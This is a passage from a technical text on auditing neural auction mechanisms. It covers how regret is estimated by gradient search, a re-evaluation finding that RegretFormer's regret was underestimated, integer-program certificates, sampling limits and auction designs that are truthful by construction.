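In these examples, the auditor tests the finder on a different auction from the one under audit. A finder might do well on a first-price auction and badly on RegretFormer, whose gradients are very different. In *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022) avoided this problem for image classifiers by planting a weakness in the model being evaluated.

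One test of an attack keeps all of a classifier's layers except the last. For each test image, it trains a new last layer to separate slightly altered versions of the image from versions altered by the maximum allowed amount. If the new layer separates them perfectly, every version in the second group is a successful attack, so a good search should find one. The test then runs the original attack on the modified classifier. It also tries a similar number of random alterations to measure how hard the test is.

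Of 13 published evaluations of defences, 11 failed the test. Later attacks had already broken nine of those 11 defences, and Zimmermann and colleagues showed that stronger attacks break the other two. A failure shows that the published attack was too weak to support the claim that the defence is robust, but it doesn't prove that the defence is weak.

None of these works plants a violation in a trained auction network, but an auditor could adapt the idea. She would choose a target bid $b^*$ for each profile, well away from the truthful bid, and reduce the bidder's payment by $h$ if she submits it. The discount would shrink smoothly to zero at a distance $w$ from the target. The bidder's regret in the modified auction is then at least

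$$u_i\big(v_i, (b^*, v_{-i})\big) + h - u_i(v_i, v)$$

where both utilities come from the original network. The auditor can set $h$ so that this amount is, say, 0.05 on every profile.

She would then run the finder without changing its settings and count the profiles on which it finds a gain of at least 0.05. Repeating the test with smaller values of $w$ would show how narrow a violation has to be before the finder starts to miss it. Random sampling with the same number of network evaluations would show whether the test is too easy. The auditor chooses the shape of the discount, so a high score doesn't guarantee that the finder would detect the violations that training produces.

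The earlier two-item auction could serve as another control. Its average regret is 5/12, and a finder can detect it only by changing both bids together.

### A protocol for measuring regret

These checks work best together, because each one can catch errors that the others miss. An auditor could proceed as follows:

1. Fix the trained network and draw a set of valuation profiles that training didn't use. Use the same profiles for every search, so that any difference between estimates comes from the search.
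2. Compute the single-item bound for every bidder on every profile, and store the misreports that achieve it.
3. Run gradient ascent with several step sizes, such as 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001. Use enough steps for a bid to cross its whole range at the smallest step size.
4. Increase the number of restarts until the estimate stops rising. Then repeat the search with new random starts, and check whether the large gains appear on the same profiles as before.
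5. Add all five groups of guided starts, with $k$ above zero.
6. Train networks with other architectures on the same auction, and borrow their misreports. Try these bids as they are, and also use them as starting points for a search on the audited network.
7. For each bidder and profile, keep the most profitable bid that any of these searches evaluated, including the truthful bid. Average the gains only after this step.
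8. Run the same finder on a mechanism with known regret and on a copy of the audited network with a planted violation.

Taking the maximum in step 7 would not be safe if the auditor could only observe live auctions, because chance affects every measurement there and the largest of many noisy gains tends to be too high. Feng, Schrijvers and Sodomka designed a method for that situation in *Online Learning for Measuring Incentive Compatibility in Ad Auctions* (2019). In simulations of search-advertising auctions, one version of it sometimes estimated more regret than was possible.

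Because the final estimate is still only a lower bound, the auditor should publish it with the optimiser, $L$, $R$, $\gamma$, the starting bids, the number of profiles and the results of the controls. Reporting how often each search found the best misreport would also help. If the last search added still found better bids on many profiles, more searching would probably raise the estimate further.

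Publishing the search settings lets readers judge a regret estimate. *Opening the Black Box of Neural Auction Mechanisms* (Kong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that its estimate lies between zero and the true regret, and gives the settings used to find it. The paper studies CITransNet, an auction network that also takes in public information about the bidders and items. The search uses three repeats of 20 starts, each with 200 Adam steps of 0.001. Readers can work out from these settings that a bid moves by only about 0.2 on each item. CITransNet's standard evaluation has the same limit, and You and colleagues found that this evaluation substantially underestimates regret.

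## A mechanism that passed the cross-test and failed a stronger search

In the 2022 cross-test, misreports found on other networks never gained significantly more on RegretFormer than misreports found on RegretFormer itself. In January 2026, You and colleagues tried other ways of searching for misreports on a RegretFormer trained for the 3×10 auction. The standard search found a regret of 0.005, and the strongest alternative found 0.366. They also re-examined RegretNet, ALGnet and CITransNet, and found no violation close to that size.

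### Swapping the search settings

Each of the four networks had its own standard search:

| Network | Step size $\gamma$ | Restarts $L$ | Steps per restart $R$ | Total steps per bidder and profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RegretNet | 0.1 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 2,000,000 |
| ALGnet | 0.001 | 300 | 300 | 90,000 |
| RegretFormer | 0.1 | 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| CITransNet | 0.001 | 100 | 200 | 20,000 |

You et al. measured the regret of each network's official implementation in the 3×10 auction, using its own settings and those of the other networks. They left CITransNet out of this experiment because its bidders' values follow a different distribution.

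| Regret of | RegretNet's settings | ALGnet's settings | RegretFormer's settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| RegretNet | 0.00162 | 0.00040 | 0.00155 |
| ALGnet | 0.00478 | 0.00156 | 0.00389 |
| RegretFormer | 0.01059 | 0.14402 | 0.00517 |

A search with RegretNet's settings uses 2,000 times as many steps as one with RegretFormer's own settings, but it only doubled RegretFormer's estimated regret. A search with ALGnet's settings uses less than a twentieth as many steps as the RegretNet search and found almost 14 times as much regret. ALGnet's search has fewer starts and shorter runs, which would normally make it weaker, so its smaller step size probably explains the increase.

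If the search used Adam, ALGnet's settings let a bid move by only about 0.3 on each item, so on many profiles the profitable misreports must lie fairly close to some of the 300 random starts. That suggests RegretFormer has many violations spread across the range of bids rather than one rare peak. Evaluating 300 random bids without gradient steps would be a simple check, but You et al. don't report this test.

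The swap also allows a comparison of two networks under the same search. With ALGnet's settings, RegretFormer's estimated regret is 360 times RegretNet's.

### Regret under guided search

Guided search, which starts gradient ascent from bids that look promising item by item, found even more. The table compares its results with those from each network's own settings. It lists RegretFormer at the two regret budgets that Ivanov and colleagues used, expressed as shares of revenue.

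| Auction | Network | Revenue | Regret, own settings | Regret, guided search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1×2 | RegretFormer, 0.1% | 0.575 | 0.00121 | 0.00171 |
| 1×2 | RegretFormer, 0.01% | 0.555 | 0.00009 | 0.00021 |
| 2×2 | RegretFormer, 0.1% | 0.902 | 0.00059 | 0.02165 |
| 2×2 | RegretFormer, 0.01% | 0.862 | 0.00004 | 0.01831 |
| 2×5 | RegretFormer, 0.1% | 2.46 | 0.00154 | 0.04255 |
| 3×10 | RegretFormer, 0.1% | 6.18 | 0.00517 | 0.36580 |
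| 3×10 | RegretNet | 5.54 | 0.00162 | 0.00162 |
| 3×10 | ALGnet | 5.55 | 0.00156 | 0.00473 |
| 5×10 | RegretNet | 6.76 | 0.00472 | 0.00525 |
| 5×10 | ALGnet | 6.74 | 0.00248 | 0.00519 |
| 2×5, public information | CITransNet | not given | 0.00011 | 0.00069 |
| 3×10, public information | CITransNet | not given | 0.00024 | 0.00482 |

For RegretNet and ALGnet in the two-item auctions, the estimates changed by at most 0.00001.

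In CITransNet's auctions, every bidder and item has a public type from 1 to 10, and these types determine the centre of the distribution from which a bidder's value is drawn. CITransNet's regret rose twentyfold in its larger setting, but only to about the level of ALGnet's. You et al. attribute the underestimated regret to a search with too few steps and too few starts.

RegretFormer's violation in the 3×10 auction is much larger. The highest of three uniform values averages 0.75, so the ten items are worth at most 7.5 in total on average, even if each goes to the bidder who values it most. RegretFormer collects 6.18, which leaves honest bidders at most 1.32 between them, or 0.44 each. If the regret of 0.366 is an average per bidder, the best misreports would raise a bidder's utility by at least 83%, and the three bidders' total regret would be about 18% of revenue, or 178 times the budget.

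The two-item auctions make the size of the search space a less likely explanation. A bidder chooses two numbers in both 1×2 and 2×2, yet guided search raised the estimate by less than half in the first auction and 37-fold in the second, with the looser budget. The shape of the utility function probably matters more here than the number of items.

The 2×2 results also suggest that the regret budget did little to control actual regret. Tightening it from 0.1% to 0.01% cut the regret found with RegretFormer's own settings by 93%, but cut the regret found by guided search by only 15%. Training appears to have removed the violations its own search could find and left most of the others.

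### Why the cross-test could miss it

Ivanov and colleagues tested RegretFormer with misreports found on three architectures. All three searches used Adam with a step size of 0.1 for 1,000 steps, apparently from a single random start. If those settings worked badly on RegretFormer, changing only the network might not have exposed the problem. This is an inference that neither paper tests directly.

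The step size could easily create such a blind spot, because Adam moves the bid on every item at once. With ten items and $\gamma = 0.1$, the first step covers a distance of about

$$0.1 \times \sqrt{10} \approx 0.32$$

which is enough to jump over a narrow region of profitable bids. With $\gamma = 0.001$, the distance is 0.003. RegretFormer also trained against a search with the large step size, so violations that this search tended to miss were the most likely to survive.

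But the cross-test could have failed even if the searches on the other two architectures were strong. In the settings swap, a search with RegretFormer's settings found 0.00155 of regret on RegretNet, almost as much as the 0.00162 found by RegretNet's own much longer search. This kind of search seems to work well on RegretNet, but the misreports it finds there may have little to do with the violations in RegretFormer. A better search on RegretNet might have produced much the same bids, in which case the cross-test would still have missed the problem.

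The 2022 test would then have missed RegretFormer's largest violations because the direct search used a poorly suited step size and the borrowed misreports didn't transfer to those violations. Changing the settings on the same network, as the 2026 swap did, mattered far more than changing the network that supplied the misreports while keeping the settings fixed, as the 2022 test did.

A large step size doesn't always hide regret, though. RegretNet was also trained against a search with steps of 0.1, and a search with smaller steps found no extra regret in it. RegretFormer's attention layers or its larger number of parameters may let it learn sharper changes in allocation and price. You et al. didn't vary architecture and size separately, so we can't tell from their results which is responsible.

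### Another reading of the distillation result

The re-evaluation also affects how to read the distillation experiment. In the 3×10 auction, a RegretNet student matched its RegretFormer teacher's revenue but had much higher regret (0.027). Ivanov and colleagues attributed the higher regret to the student's training or its architecture.

A third possibility, also an inference, is that the student learned some of the teacher's real violations and that a gradient search could find them more easily on the student than on the teacher.

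The simplest version of this idea, that both networks have the same violations at the same bids, doesn't fit the data. If it were true, the student's misreports should have gained about 0.027 on both networks, but they gained only 0.0026 on the teacher. The student might instead have learned a smoothed version of the teacher, with one broad hill in place of many narrow peaks. The top of that hill could fall between two of the teacher's peaks.

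An ordinary copying error would also explain the gap. Each bidder pays about 2.06 on average, so an error of 1.2% of that amount would account for the whole difference between the two gains. Searching on the teacher from the student's misreports, with a step size of 0.001, could separate the explanations. If the gains rose quickly from most of those starts, the smoothing explanation would look more likely.

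### How the ranking changes

RegretFormer's main selling point was its higher revenue, so it matters how much of that revenue would remain if the auction had to be truthful. For an auction with revenue $P$ and regret $R$, the conversion formula $(\sqrt{P} - \sqrt{R})^2$ gives a guaranteed revenue when there is one bidder, but the guarantee is still a conjecture for several bidders. According to Rahme and colleagues, a version holds for several bidders under a weaker form of truthfulness, in which honest bidding only has to be best on average over the rivals' honest bids.

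With several bidders, $R$ is their total regret. You and colleagues don't state whether their figures are totals or averages per bidder, but those for RegretNet are almost certainly averages. Rahme and colleagues retrained RegretNet and found average regrets of 0.0017 in 3×10 and 0.0047 in 5×10, very close to the 0.00162 and 0.00472 in the re-evaluation. The scores below therefore use three times the 3×10 regrets.

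| Mechanism (3×10) | Revenue | Score with regret from own settings | Score with regret from guided search |
|---|---|---|---|
| RegretFormer | 6.18 | 5.58 | 2.07 |
| ALGnet | 5.55 | 5.23 | 5.00 |
| RegretNet | 5.54 | 5.22 | 5.22 |
| Myerson's auction for each item | 5.31 | 5.31 | 5.31 |

The revised estimates reverse the order of the three networks. Only RegretFormer beats selling each item in a separate Myerson auction under the original estimates, and no network does under the revised ones.

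The reversal doesn't depend on the exact result of the guided search. RegretFormer ranks below RegretNet once its average regret exceeds about 0.014, and the search with ALGnet's settings found ten times that much. The search with RegretNet's settings found 0.011, so an auditor who used only those settings would still have ranked RegretFormer first.

It is less clear for RegretFormer than for RegretNet whether the reported regret is an average over bidders or a total. In the 3×10 auction, the re-evaluation lists a regret of 0.00517 with RegretFormer's own settings. This is 2.9 times the average of 0.00179 that Ivanov and colleagues published for the same auction and budget, about what we would expect if the newer figure were a total for three bidders. In the 2×2 auction, however, the re-evaluation lists 0.00059, which is close to the published average of 0.00054 and well below the corresponding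 total of 0.00108. If the 3×10 figures are totals, RegretFormer's score falls from 5.83 to 3.54, which is still the worst.

The score of 2.07 comes from a formula that gives a guaranteed minimum, so a different conversion of RegretFormer into a truthful mechanism might keep more of the revenue. The guarantee is especially weak when regrets are large.

The ranking is more stable in the 1×2 auction, where the formula is proven. RegretFormer with the tight budget scores 0.541 on the original estimate and 0.534 on the revised one. RegretNet scores 0.531 on both, so RegretFormer stays narrowly ahead.

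### Doubts about the re-evaluation

A profitable misreport is a violation no matter which optimiser found it, so some doubts about the search matter less than they might seem to. You and colleagues describe plain gradient steps, while Ivanov and colleagues used Adam, and the same step size can move a bid by very different amounts under the two methods. If the re-evaluation did use plain steps, its "own settings" search isn't quite the one from 2022, and the explanation based on Adam's step size would need changing. The preprint also omits the guided search's step size and number of steps, which makes the result harder to reproduce but doesn't make the gains less real.

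A more important question is whether the two papers studied the same network. You et al. used the official code but don't specify whether they loaded the released networks or trained new ones. The reported results for the 3×10 RegretFormer differ in revenue as well as regret. Theirs earned 6.18, compared with 6.121 in the main comparison from 2022. That gap is about three times the typical standard deviation of revenue between training runs, which was 0.019. A newly trained network could have violations that the 2022 networks lacked. Even then, the result would show that the standard search can miss violations.

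The regret itself could depend on how the search handles bids outside the allowed range. The preprint refers to "projected" gradient ascent, which moves such bids back inside, but its update formula has no projection. RegretFormer charges each bidder a fraction of the value she reports. Suppose a bidder enters −1 for an item, still receives it with probability 0.1 and pays half the reported value. Her expected payment is then −0.05, so the auction pays her. A search that allowed negative bids would count this as regret, although no bidder could submit such a bid.

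This error is particularly likely to affect guided search on RegretFormer because the search adds so much noise to some of its starting bids. In the noisy copies of the truthful bid, about 45% of the entries fall below 0 or above 1. If the software does move them back, they become exactly 0 or 1, which might help the search by making it try more extreme bids. The swap with ALGnet's settings is less likely to be affected because all of its starting bids are within the range and its steps are small. Its estimate of 0.144 is therefore safer than the 0.366 from guided search. The same settings also found almost no regret on RegretNet, which uses the same payment rule, and this is evidence against a general error of this kind.

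The guided search on RegretNet was less thorough than the one on RegretFormer, because none of its starting points were random or noisy. The finding that RegretNet's regret stays at 0.00162 therefore needs support from RegretNet's own search with 1,000 random starts. You et al. also checked guided search against an exhaustive grid only on ALGnet, whose misreports seem to be much easier to find. They give no error bars, but with 10,000 profiles, sampling error is unlikely to explain differences as large as RegretFormer's.

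High revenue provides some evidence that doesn't depend on a search. In the 2×2 auction, the 2022 RegretFormer earned 0.908, more than the ceiling of 0.892 from Jiang and colleagues, so it can't have been truthful. That leaves open how large its regret was. Turning the conversion formula around gives a minimum. If the best truthful revenue is at most $P^*$, a mechanism that earns $P > P^*$ must have a total regret of at least

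$$(\sqrt{P} - \sqrt{P^*})^2$$

In the 2×2 case, this is only 0.00007, even if the conjecture for several bidders is true. Revenue alone therefore can't show whether the regret is 0.0005, as published in 2022, or 0.02, as found in 2026.

In its headline comparison, the preprint also describes the rise from 0.00517 to 0.36580 as "over 40 times", but the ratio is about 71. The abstract mentions regret several hundred times larger than reported, which fits only one row of the results, the 2×2 RegretFormer with the tight budget.

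You and colleagues submitted the preprint on 20 January 2026. A three-page version, *Bridging the Gap Between Estimated and True Regret in Deep Learning* (You, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026), appeared in May at AAMAS, a conference on multi-agent systems. It corrected the ratio to "over 70 times" and added a co-author, but the 3×10 results are the same. It also labels 0.00517 as RegretFormer's "reported" regret, although the 2022 paper reported 0.00179. Apparently nobody has published a reply or an independent replication, so the evidence still comes from one team's experiments.

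Outsiders could test the central claim with little computation by running an exhaustive grid search, over bids within the range, on the trained 2×2 auction networks that Ivanov, Safiulin and colleagues released. If the 25.5-hour grid search on ALGnet covered all 10,000 test profiles, 100 profiles would take about 15 minutes at the same speed, or longer if RegretFormer is slower to evaluate. An average regret near 0.02 would confirm that the 2022 networks had the problem too. An average near 0.0005 would suggest that the violations came from new training runs or from an error in the re-evaluation.

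## Upper bounds, sampled bidders and mechanisms truthful by design

Every search described so far gives only a lower bound on regret. An upper bound needs an argument that covers every possible bid, including untried ones. Curry and colleagues do this for small networks with a mixed-integer program, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. The resulting certificate is a proved limit on what one bidder could gain by misreporting on one valuation profile.

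### Writing the auction as an integer program

The method works on networks built from ReLU units. A ReLU unit passes on its input if the input is positive and outputs zero otherwise. Suppose a unit has input $\hat x$ and output $x$, and its input always lies between $l$ and $u$, where $l$ is negative and $u$ is positive. The program describes the unit exactly with these constraints:

$$x \ge 0,\quad x \ge \hat x,\quad x \le u\,\delta,\quad x \le \hat x - l(1-\delta),\quad \delta \in \{0,1\}$$

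The constraints force $x = \hat x$ when $\delta = 1$ and $x = 0$ when $\delta = 0$. The connections between units are weighted sums, which are already linear. The program fixes the rivals' bids, treats the bidder's own bid as unknown and maximises her utility at her true valuation. Subtracting her truthful utility from the maximum gives her exact regret on that profile.

To avoid trying every bid, the solver first lets each $\delta$ take any value between 0 and 1, which turns the problem into an ordinary linear program. This adds possibilities that the real network doesn't have, so the answer may be too high but never too low. For example, a unit whose input lies between −1 and 1 could now output 0.5 at an input of 0, where the real output is 0. The solver then picks one $\delta$ and solves the problem again with it set to 0 and with it set to 1. It discards any case whose upper bound is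 below the gain from a bid it has already found. The search ends when the gain from the best bid found matches the highest remaining bound. If an auditor stops the solver early, that bound is still valid but looser.

RegretNet needs several changes before this works. Its softmax contains exponentials, which linear constraints can't represent exactly. Curry and colleagues replace it with sparsemax, which subtracts the same number from every score and sets negative results to zero, with the number chosen so that the results add up to 1. For scores of 1, 0.5 and −0.5, softmax gives probabilities of about 0.55, 0.33 and 0.12, while sparsemax subtracts 0.25 and gives 0.75, 0.25 and 0. They also replace the sigmoid in the payment network with a function made of straight segments.

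The payment rule is harder to handle. A bidder pays a fraction $\tilde p_i$ of the reported value of her allocation, $\sum_j z_{ij} b_{ij}$. Her bid, her chances of winning and the fraction are all unknowns in the program, so the payment multiplies unknowns together. Curry and colleagues tried two solutions:

- They kept the payment rule and used a solver that accepts products of two variables. An extra variable $y_i = \sum_j z_{ij} b_{ij}$ turns the payment into $\tilde p_i y_i$.
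- They let the network output the payment directly. This removes the products, but also the guarantee that a truthful bidder never pays more than her allocation is worth to her.

With direct payments, the training loss penalises overcharging, and the network learns by copying a standard RegretNet, which makes training more stable. In the two-item auctions, these networks overcharged bidders on about 5% of profiles, by at most 0.008.

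### Solve times and exact regret

The table shows the results for the first bidder in each auction. Some networks had an extra training term that encourages each ReLU unit to stay either on or off for all bids. A unit that never switches needs no $\delta$, so the program is easier to solve.

| Auction | Payment | Extra training term | Mean solve time | Revenue | Gain found by gradient search | Exact regret | Share found |
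|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1×2 | Fraction | No | 25.6 s | 0.593 | 0.014 | 0.019 | 73% |
| 1×2 | Fraction | Yes | 7.2 s | 0.569 | 0.003 | 0.004 | 70% |
| 1×2 | Direct | Yes | 0.03 s | 0.568 | 0.009 | 0.011 | 84% |
| 2×2 | Fraction | No | 13.9 s | 0.876 | 0.009 | 0.014 | 64% |
| 2×2 | Fraction | Yes | 5.8 s | 0.874 | 0.008 | 0.013 | 63% |
| 2×2 | Direct | Yes | 5.5 s | 0.882 | 0.006 | 0.011 | 53% |

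The last column breaks down the range of 53% to 84% mentioned earlier for the 1,000-step gradient search.

The exact figures also show that these auctions are some way from truthful. The original RegretNet earned about the same in the 2×2 auction with an estimated regret below 0.001, and its true regret might still be below 0.011 even if the search missed much of it. Curry and colleagues acknowledge that their auctions perform worse, and don't know whether the cause is the architecture or the tuning.

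The largest auction Curry and colleagues tried had three bidders and three items (3×3), with direct payments. Certifying one bidder on one profile took 72 seconds on average, compared with 5 seconds in 3×2 and 161 seconds in 2×3. They solved 250 random cases for each of these larger auctions. Extra items generally slow the solver down because they add unknown bids, while extra rivals matter less because their bids are fixed. At 72 seconds each, certifying all three bidders on 10,000 profiles would take 25 days on one machine.

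A certificate applies only to the network in the program. RegretNet and RegretFormer use softmax, tanh and sigmoid functions, and RegretFormer's attention layers also multiply bid-dependent quantities. An auditor could train a simpler copy and certify that instead. If a bidder's utility on the copy were always within $\varepsilon$ of her utility on the original, her regret on the original would be at most $2\varepsilon$ above the certified figure. But the auditor would need to prove that $\varepsilon$ holds for every bid, which again requires an exact analysis of the original network.

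### Proving truthfulness for every profile

Covering all profiles at once is harder because the true valuations become unknowns too. The program must then multiply them by the chances of winning and include one copy of the network for the truthful bid and another for the misreport.

With a single item, the multiplication can be avoided. An auction that always gives the item to one bidder or keeps it is truthful if a winner who raises her bid still wins, and if she pays the lowest bid that would have won. *Extending Myerson's Optimal Auctions to Correlated Bidders via Neural Network Interpolation* (Guo, Liu and Conitzer, 2026) verifies the first condition for small ReLU networks. For each bidder $i$ and each other outcome $j$ (another bidder wins or nobody does), an integer program searches for the largest increase in $i$'s bid that changes the outcome from $i$ winning to $j$, treating all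 the other bids as unknowns too. With $n$ bidders there are $n^2$ such programs. If none of them finds an increase, the condition holds for every possible bid profile, and the auctioneer can calculate truthful payments from the allocation rule.

Guo and colleagues applied this to a version of RegretNet with two hidden layers of 50 units. They discarded its payment network after training and derived the payments from the allocation. Verification took 21 to 100 minutes per auction for ten auctions with five bidders each. Every RegretNet they reported passed, so each was exactly truthful with its new payments.

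With two bidders, the verified RegretNets earned more than a simple second-price auction with the best minimum price, but with five bidders they earned slightly less. The bidders' values were correlated, and Guo and colleagues measured revenue against an upper limit that truthful auctions generally can't reach. On average, the RegretNets fell short of this limit by 2.7% with two bidders and 2.8% with five, while the second-price auction fell short by 4.2% and 2.4%. Guo and colleagues suggest that RegretNet may need more training with three or more bidders.

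The paper's main method trains a smaller network to imitate an allocation rule that would maximise revenue if truthfulness didn't matter. It came within 0.3% of the limit for two bidders and 0.9% for five. The original rule usually breaks the monotonicity condition, but the small network often satisfies it because it is too simple to copy the irregularities.

That helps with designing auctions but is a problem for auditing them. Guo and colleagues propose that auditors could check any mechanism by training a small network to imitate it and verifying the imitation, but their results show that the imitation can pass when the original fails.

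### Rare gains that a sample misses

Without a proof that covers every profile, an auditor has to rely on a sample. Even if the auditor finds the exact maximum gain from misreporting on each sampled profile, other profiles might still allow large gains. In the 2×2 auctions that Curry and colleagues certified, average regret was between 0.011 and 0.017, but a few profiles had a regret of about 0.1.

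Suppose a bidder can gain 0.5 on one profile in every thousand and nothing on the rest. Average regret is then only 0.0005, and a sample of 1,000 independent profiles has a 37% chance of containing none of the profitable ones.

If a share $q$ of profiles contain a gain that the finder would detect, the chance that it finds none on $N$ independent profiles is $(1-q)^N$. For $N = 10{,}000$, this chance falls to 5% when $q$ is about 0.0003. If the finder reports no gain on 10,000 profiles, the auditor can therefore say with 95% confidence that fewer than about 3 profiles in 10,000 contain a gain this finder would detect. Every profile could still contain gains that the finder always misses.

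Even with a perfect finder, this result is compatible with a noticeable average regret. With ten items worth up to 1 each, a bidder can gain at most 10. A gain of that size on 3 profiles in 10,000 would add 0.003 to her average regret, nearly twice what the standard search found for RegretNet in the 3×10 auction.

Trained networks usually show some small gain, so an auditor would do better to choose a threshold in advance, such as 0.05, and count the profiles above it. If 5 out of 10,000 exceed the threshold, the 95% upper limit on the true rate is about 10.5 in 10,000. The profiles have to be new. If the auditor compares many networks on the same profiles and keeps the one with the fewest large gains, the limit no longer holds for that network, because its low count is partly due to luck.

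RegretNet comes with a theorem about average regret. With $K$ sampled profiles and $n$ bidders, Dütting and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\frac1n\sum_i r_i(w) \;\le\; \frac1n\sum_i \hat r_i(w) + 2\Delta_K + C'\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{K}}$$

Here $r_i(w)$ is bidder $i$'s average regret over the whole distribution, $\hat r_i(w)$ is her average regret on the sample, and $C'$ is an unspecified constant. The term $\Delta_K$ depends on how many substantially different auctions the architecture can represent. The inequality holds for all of those auctions at once, so it applies even to the profiles used in training. Valuations are scaled so that no bundle is worth more than 1. Because $C'$ is unspecified, the inequality doesn't directly give a numerical limit.

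The theorem assumes that the exact maximum on each sampled profile is known, so an auditor who uses a finder's estimates must add the average search gap to the right-hand side. Integer programs remove that gap when they are fast enough to solve every sampled profile.

### Bidders who don't match the assumed distribution

These sampling limits assume that real profiles follow the distribution used in the test. An average regret of exactly zero would hold for any bidders in the same range, but a small positive average might not, because the gains may be concentrated on profiles that are more common in practice than in the test.

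Suppose two bidders compete for one item, and one of them can gain 0.15 whenever both value it above 0.97, with no other gains possible. If values are uniform between 0 and 1, both exceed 0.97 on 0.09% of profiles, so her average regret is 0.000135. If the auction mainly attracts keen bidders, whose values are uniform between 0.9 and 1, both exceed 0.97 on 9% of profiles and her average regret is 0.0135, a hundred times higher.

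A factor of a hundred is the most that this change in bidders could cause. If no profile is more than $M$ times as likely in practice as in the test, then

$$R_{\text{real}} \le M \cdot R_{\text{test}}$$

where both sides are true average regrets. In the example, each value is up to 10 times as likely as the test assumed, and with two independent values $M = 10^2 = 100$.

This limit weakens quickly in larger auctions. The 3×10 auction has 30 values. If the true density of each value is at most 10% above the assumed density at any point, $M$ can be as high as $1.1^{30}$, or about 17. A modest error in the assumed distribution could therefore raise average regret much more than the usual variation between training runs does.

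The bids may also differ from the assumed distribution because the auction isn't truthful. Regret tests set rivals' bids to their true values, but rivals may misreport when they can gain from it. In a first-price auction, bidders who expect honest rivals bid half their values, so no bidder faces the distribution the test used.

### What samples can guarantee for standard auctions

Some work provides upper bounds from samples, but for a different measure of gain. Balcan and colleagues assume that a bidder knows her own valuation but must choose her misreport before seeing the rivals' bids. They bound her largest expected gain, whatever her valuation. Economists call this an ex interim measure.

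The choice of measure makes a large difference. These are the gains over truthful bidding in a first-price auction with two bidders and uniform values:

| Measure | Gain |
|---|---|
| Best misreport when the rival's bid is known, averaged over profiles (regret) | 1/6 |
| Best misreport when the rival's bid is unknown, averaged over the bidder's values | 1/12 |
| The same, for the bidder's most profitable value (ex interim) | 1/4 |
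| Largest gain on any profile | 1 |

Balcan and colleagues draw samples of the rivals' valuations and compute the average gain for each combination of true value and misreport on a grid. The largest average, plus an error term, is with high probability an upper bound on the expected gain from misreporting. The error term accounts for the finite sample and the bids between grid points. They apply the method to first-price auctions, search-advertising auctions and several ways of selling identical units, but not to neural networks.

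The bounds hold for any distribution with independent values that meets mild conditions, so the sample has to be large. The sampling error depends on the pseudo-dimension, a measure of how complicated a family of functions is. With a pseudo-dimension of 2, two bidders, utilities between −1 and 1, and 95% confidence, the formula gives an error of about 0.15 for 10,000 samples. Reducing the error to 0.01 takes about 3.5 million samples. A trained auction network would also need proven limits on how complicated and how steep its utility functions are. With ten items, the grid would again be far too large to search.

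The method can't give an upper bound on the largest gain over all profiles, which is the last row of the table. Balcan and colleagues rule this out because a sample of any size may miss the worst profile.

In many auctions, nobody expects honest bids, so the useful question is whether bidders could gain by departing from the strategies they actually use. *Verifying Approximate Equilibrium in Auctions* (Pieroth and Sandholm, 2024) extends the method to that case. It uses samples of valuations and the corresponding bids to bound how much any bidder could gain by changing her strategy while the others keep theirs. In the two-bidder first-price auction, bidding half one's value should pass this test because it is an equilibrium, even though the auction is not truthful.

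The guarantee requires bids to change smoothly with valuations, neither too fast nor too slowly. If many valuations led to the same bid, rivals' utilities would all jump at the same point, and a grid could miss a large gain there. Bidding half one's value is acceptable because it only doubles the concentration of bids. The guarantee doesn't cover a strategy in which every bidder whose value is below a minimum price submits the same bid.

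Pieroth and Sandholm also treat correlated valuations, where a bidder can infer something about her rivals' values from her own. In that case they bound the expected gain averaged over her own valuations, so the gain at some valuations may exceed the bound. Balcan and colleagues had claimed a similar result but retracted it after Pieroth and Sandholm found an error. For auctions held in several rounds, *Computing Perfect Bayesian Equilibria in Sequential Auctions with Verification* (2023) derives a bound from best responses at a finite number of points.

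### Affine maximiser auctions

A designer can avoid measuring regret by choosing from a family of auctions that are all truthful. Affine maximiser auctions are one such family. The auction has a list of possible allocations, a weight $\mu_i > 0$ for each bidder and a bonus $\lambda_a$ for each allocation $a$. It picks the allocation $a^*$ with the highest score,

$$\sum_i \mu_i b_i(a) + \lambda_a$$

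where $b_i(a)$ is the value that bidder $i$ reports for her part of the allocation. She then pays for the effect of her presence on everyone else's part of the score:

$$p_i = \frac{1}{\mu_i}\Big[\max_a\Big(\sum_{k\ne i}\mu_k b_k(a)+\lambda_a\Big) - \Big(\sum_{k\ne i}\mu_k b_k(a^*)+\lambda_{a^*}\Big)\Big]$$

Subtracting this payment from her true value $v_i(a^*)$ gives her utility:

$$\frac{1}{\mu_i}\Big[\mu_i v_i(a^*) + \sum_{k\ne i}\mu_k b_k(a^*)+\lambda_{a^*}\Big] - \text{a constant}$$

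The constant depends only on the other bids. The expression in brackets is the auction's score, with her true value in place of her bid. If she bids truthfully, the auction maximises what she wants it to maximise, so no misreport can help her.

A second-price auction with a minimum price of 1/2 belongs to this family. All the weights are 1, and the outcome where the seller keeps the item has a bonus of 1/2. If the bids are 0.8 and 0.3, the first bidder wins and pays 0.5, because without her the best score would be the 0.5 from the seller keeping the item.

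Training adjusts the weights and bonuses, and in some versions the list of allocations, to raise revenue. The mechanism is truthful at every setting of these parameters, so the loss needs no regret term and poor training can only reduce revenue. A full list of allocations can be computationally impractical. With three bidders and ten items, there are $4^{10}$, or about a million, ways to assign each item to a bidder or leave it unsold, so learned versions may use a much shorter list.

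The main drawback is less generality, because some truthful auctions don't maximise any score of this form. *GemNet* (Wang, Jiang and Parkes, 2024) gives an example from the 2×2 auction with AMenuNet, a learned affine maximiser. When bidder 2 values the items at 0 and 0.6, AMenuNet sells nothing to bidder 1 for a large range of her values. The paper's own system sells her the first item at those values and earns more.

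### Menus that don't depend on a bidder's own bid

Wang and colleagues start from a description that fits every truthful auction. Each bidder faces a menu of bundles and prices, which may depend on the other bids but not on her own. The auction gives her the option that is best for her according to her bid. A misreport can't change the menu or get her a better option from it, so she has no reason to misreport.

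A neural network can learn such menus directly, which is enough when there is only one bidder. With several bidders, two may choose the same item. Reducing everyone's share after they choose would break truthfulness, because a bidder's final share would then depend on her rivals' choices, which her own bid affects through their menus.

GemNet solves this in two stages. During training, the loss rewards revenue and penalises menus that lead bidders to choose more of an item than is available. After training, a series of integer programs changes the prices just enough to remove the remaining conflicts. Each program fixes the rivals' bids and checks a grid of possible values for one bidder. At every grid point, she must prefer some option that is still available over every option that isn't. A solution always exists, since high enough prices would make her buy nothing.

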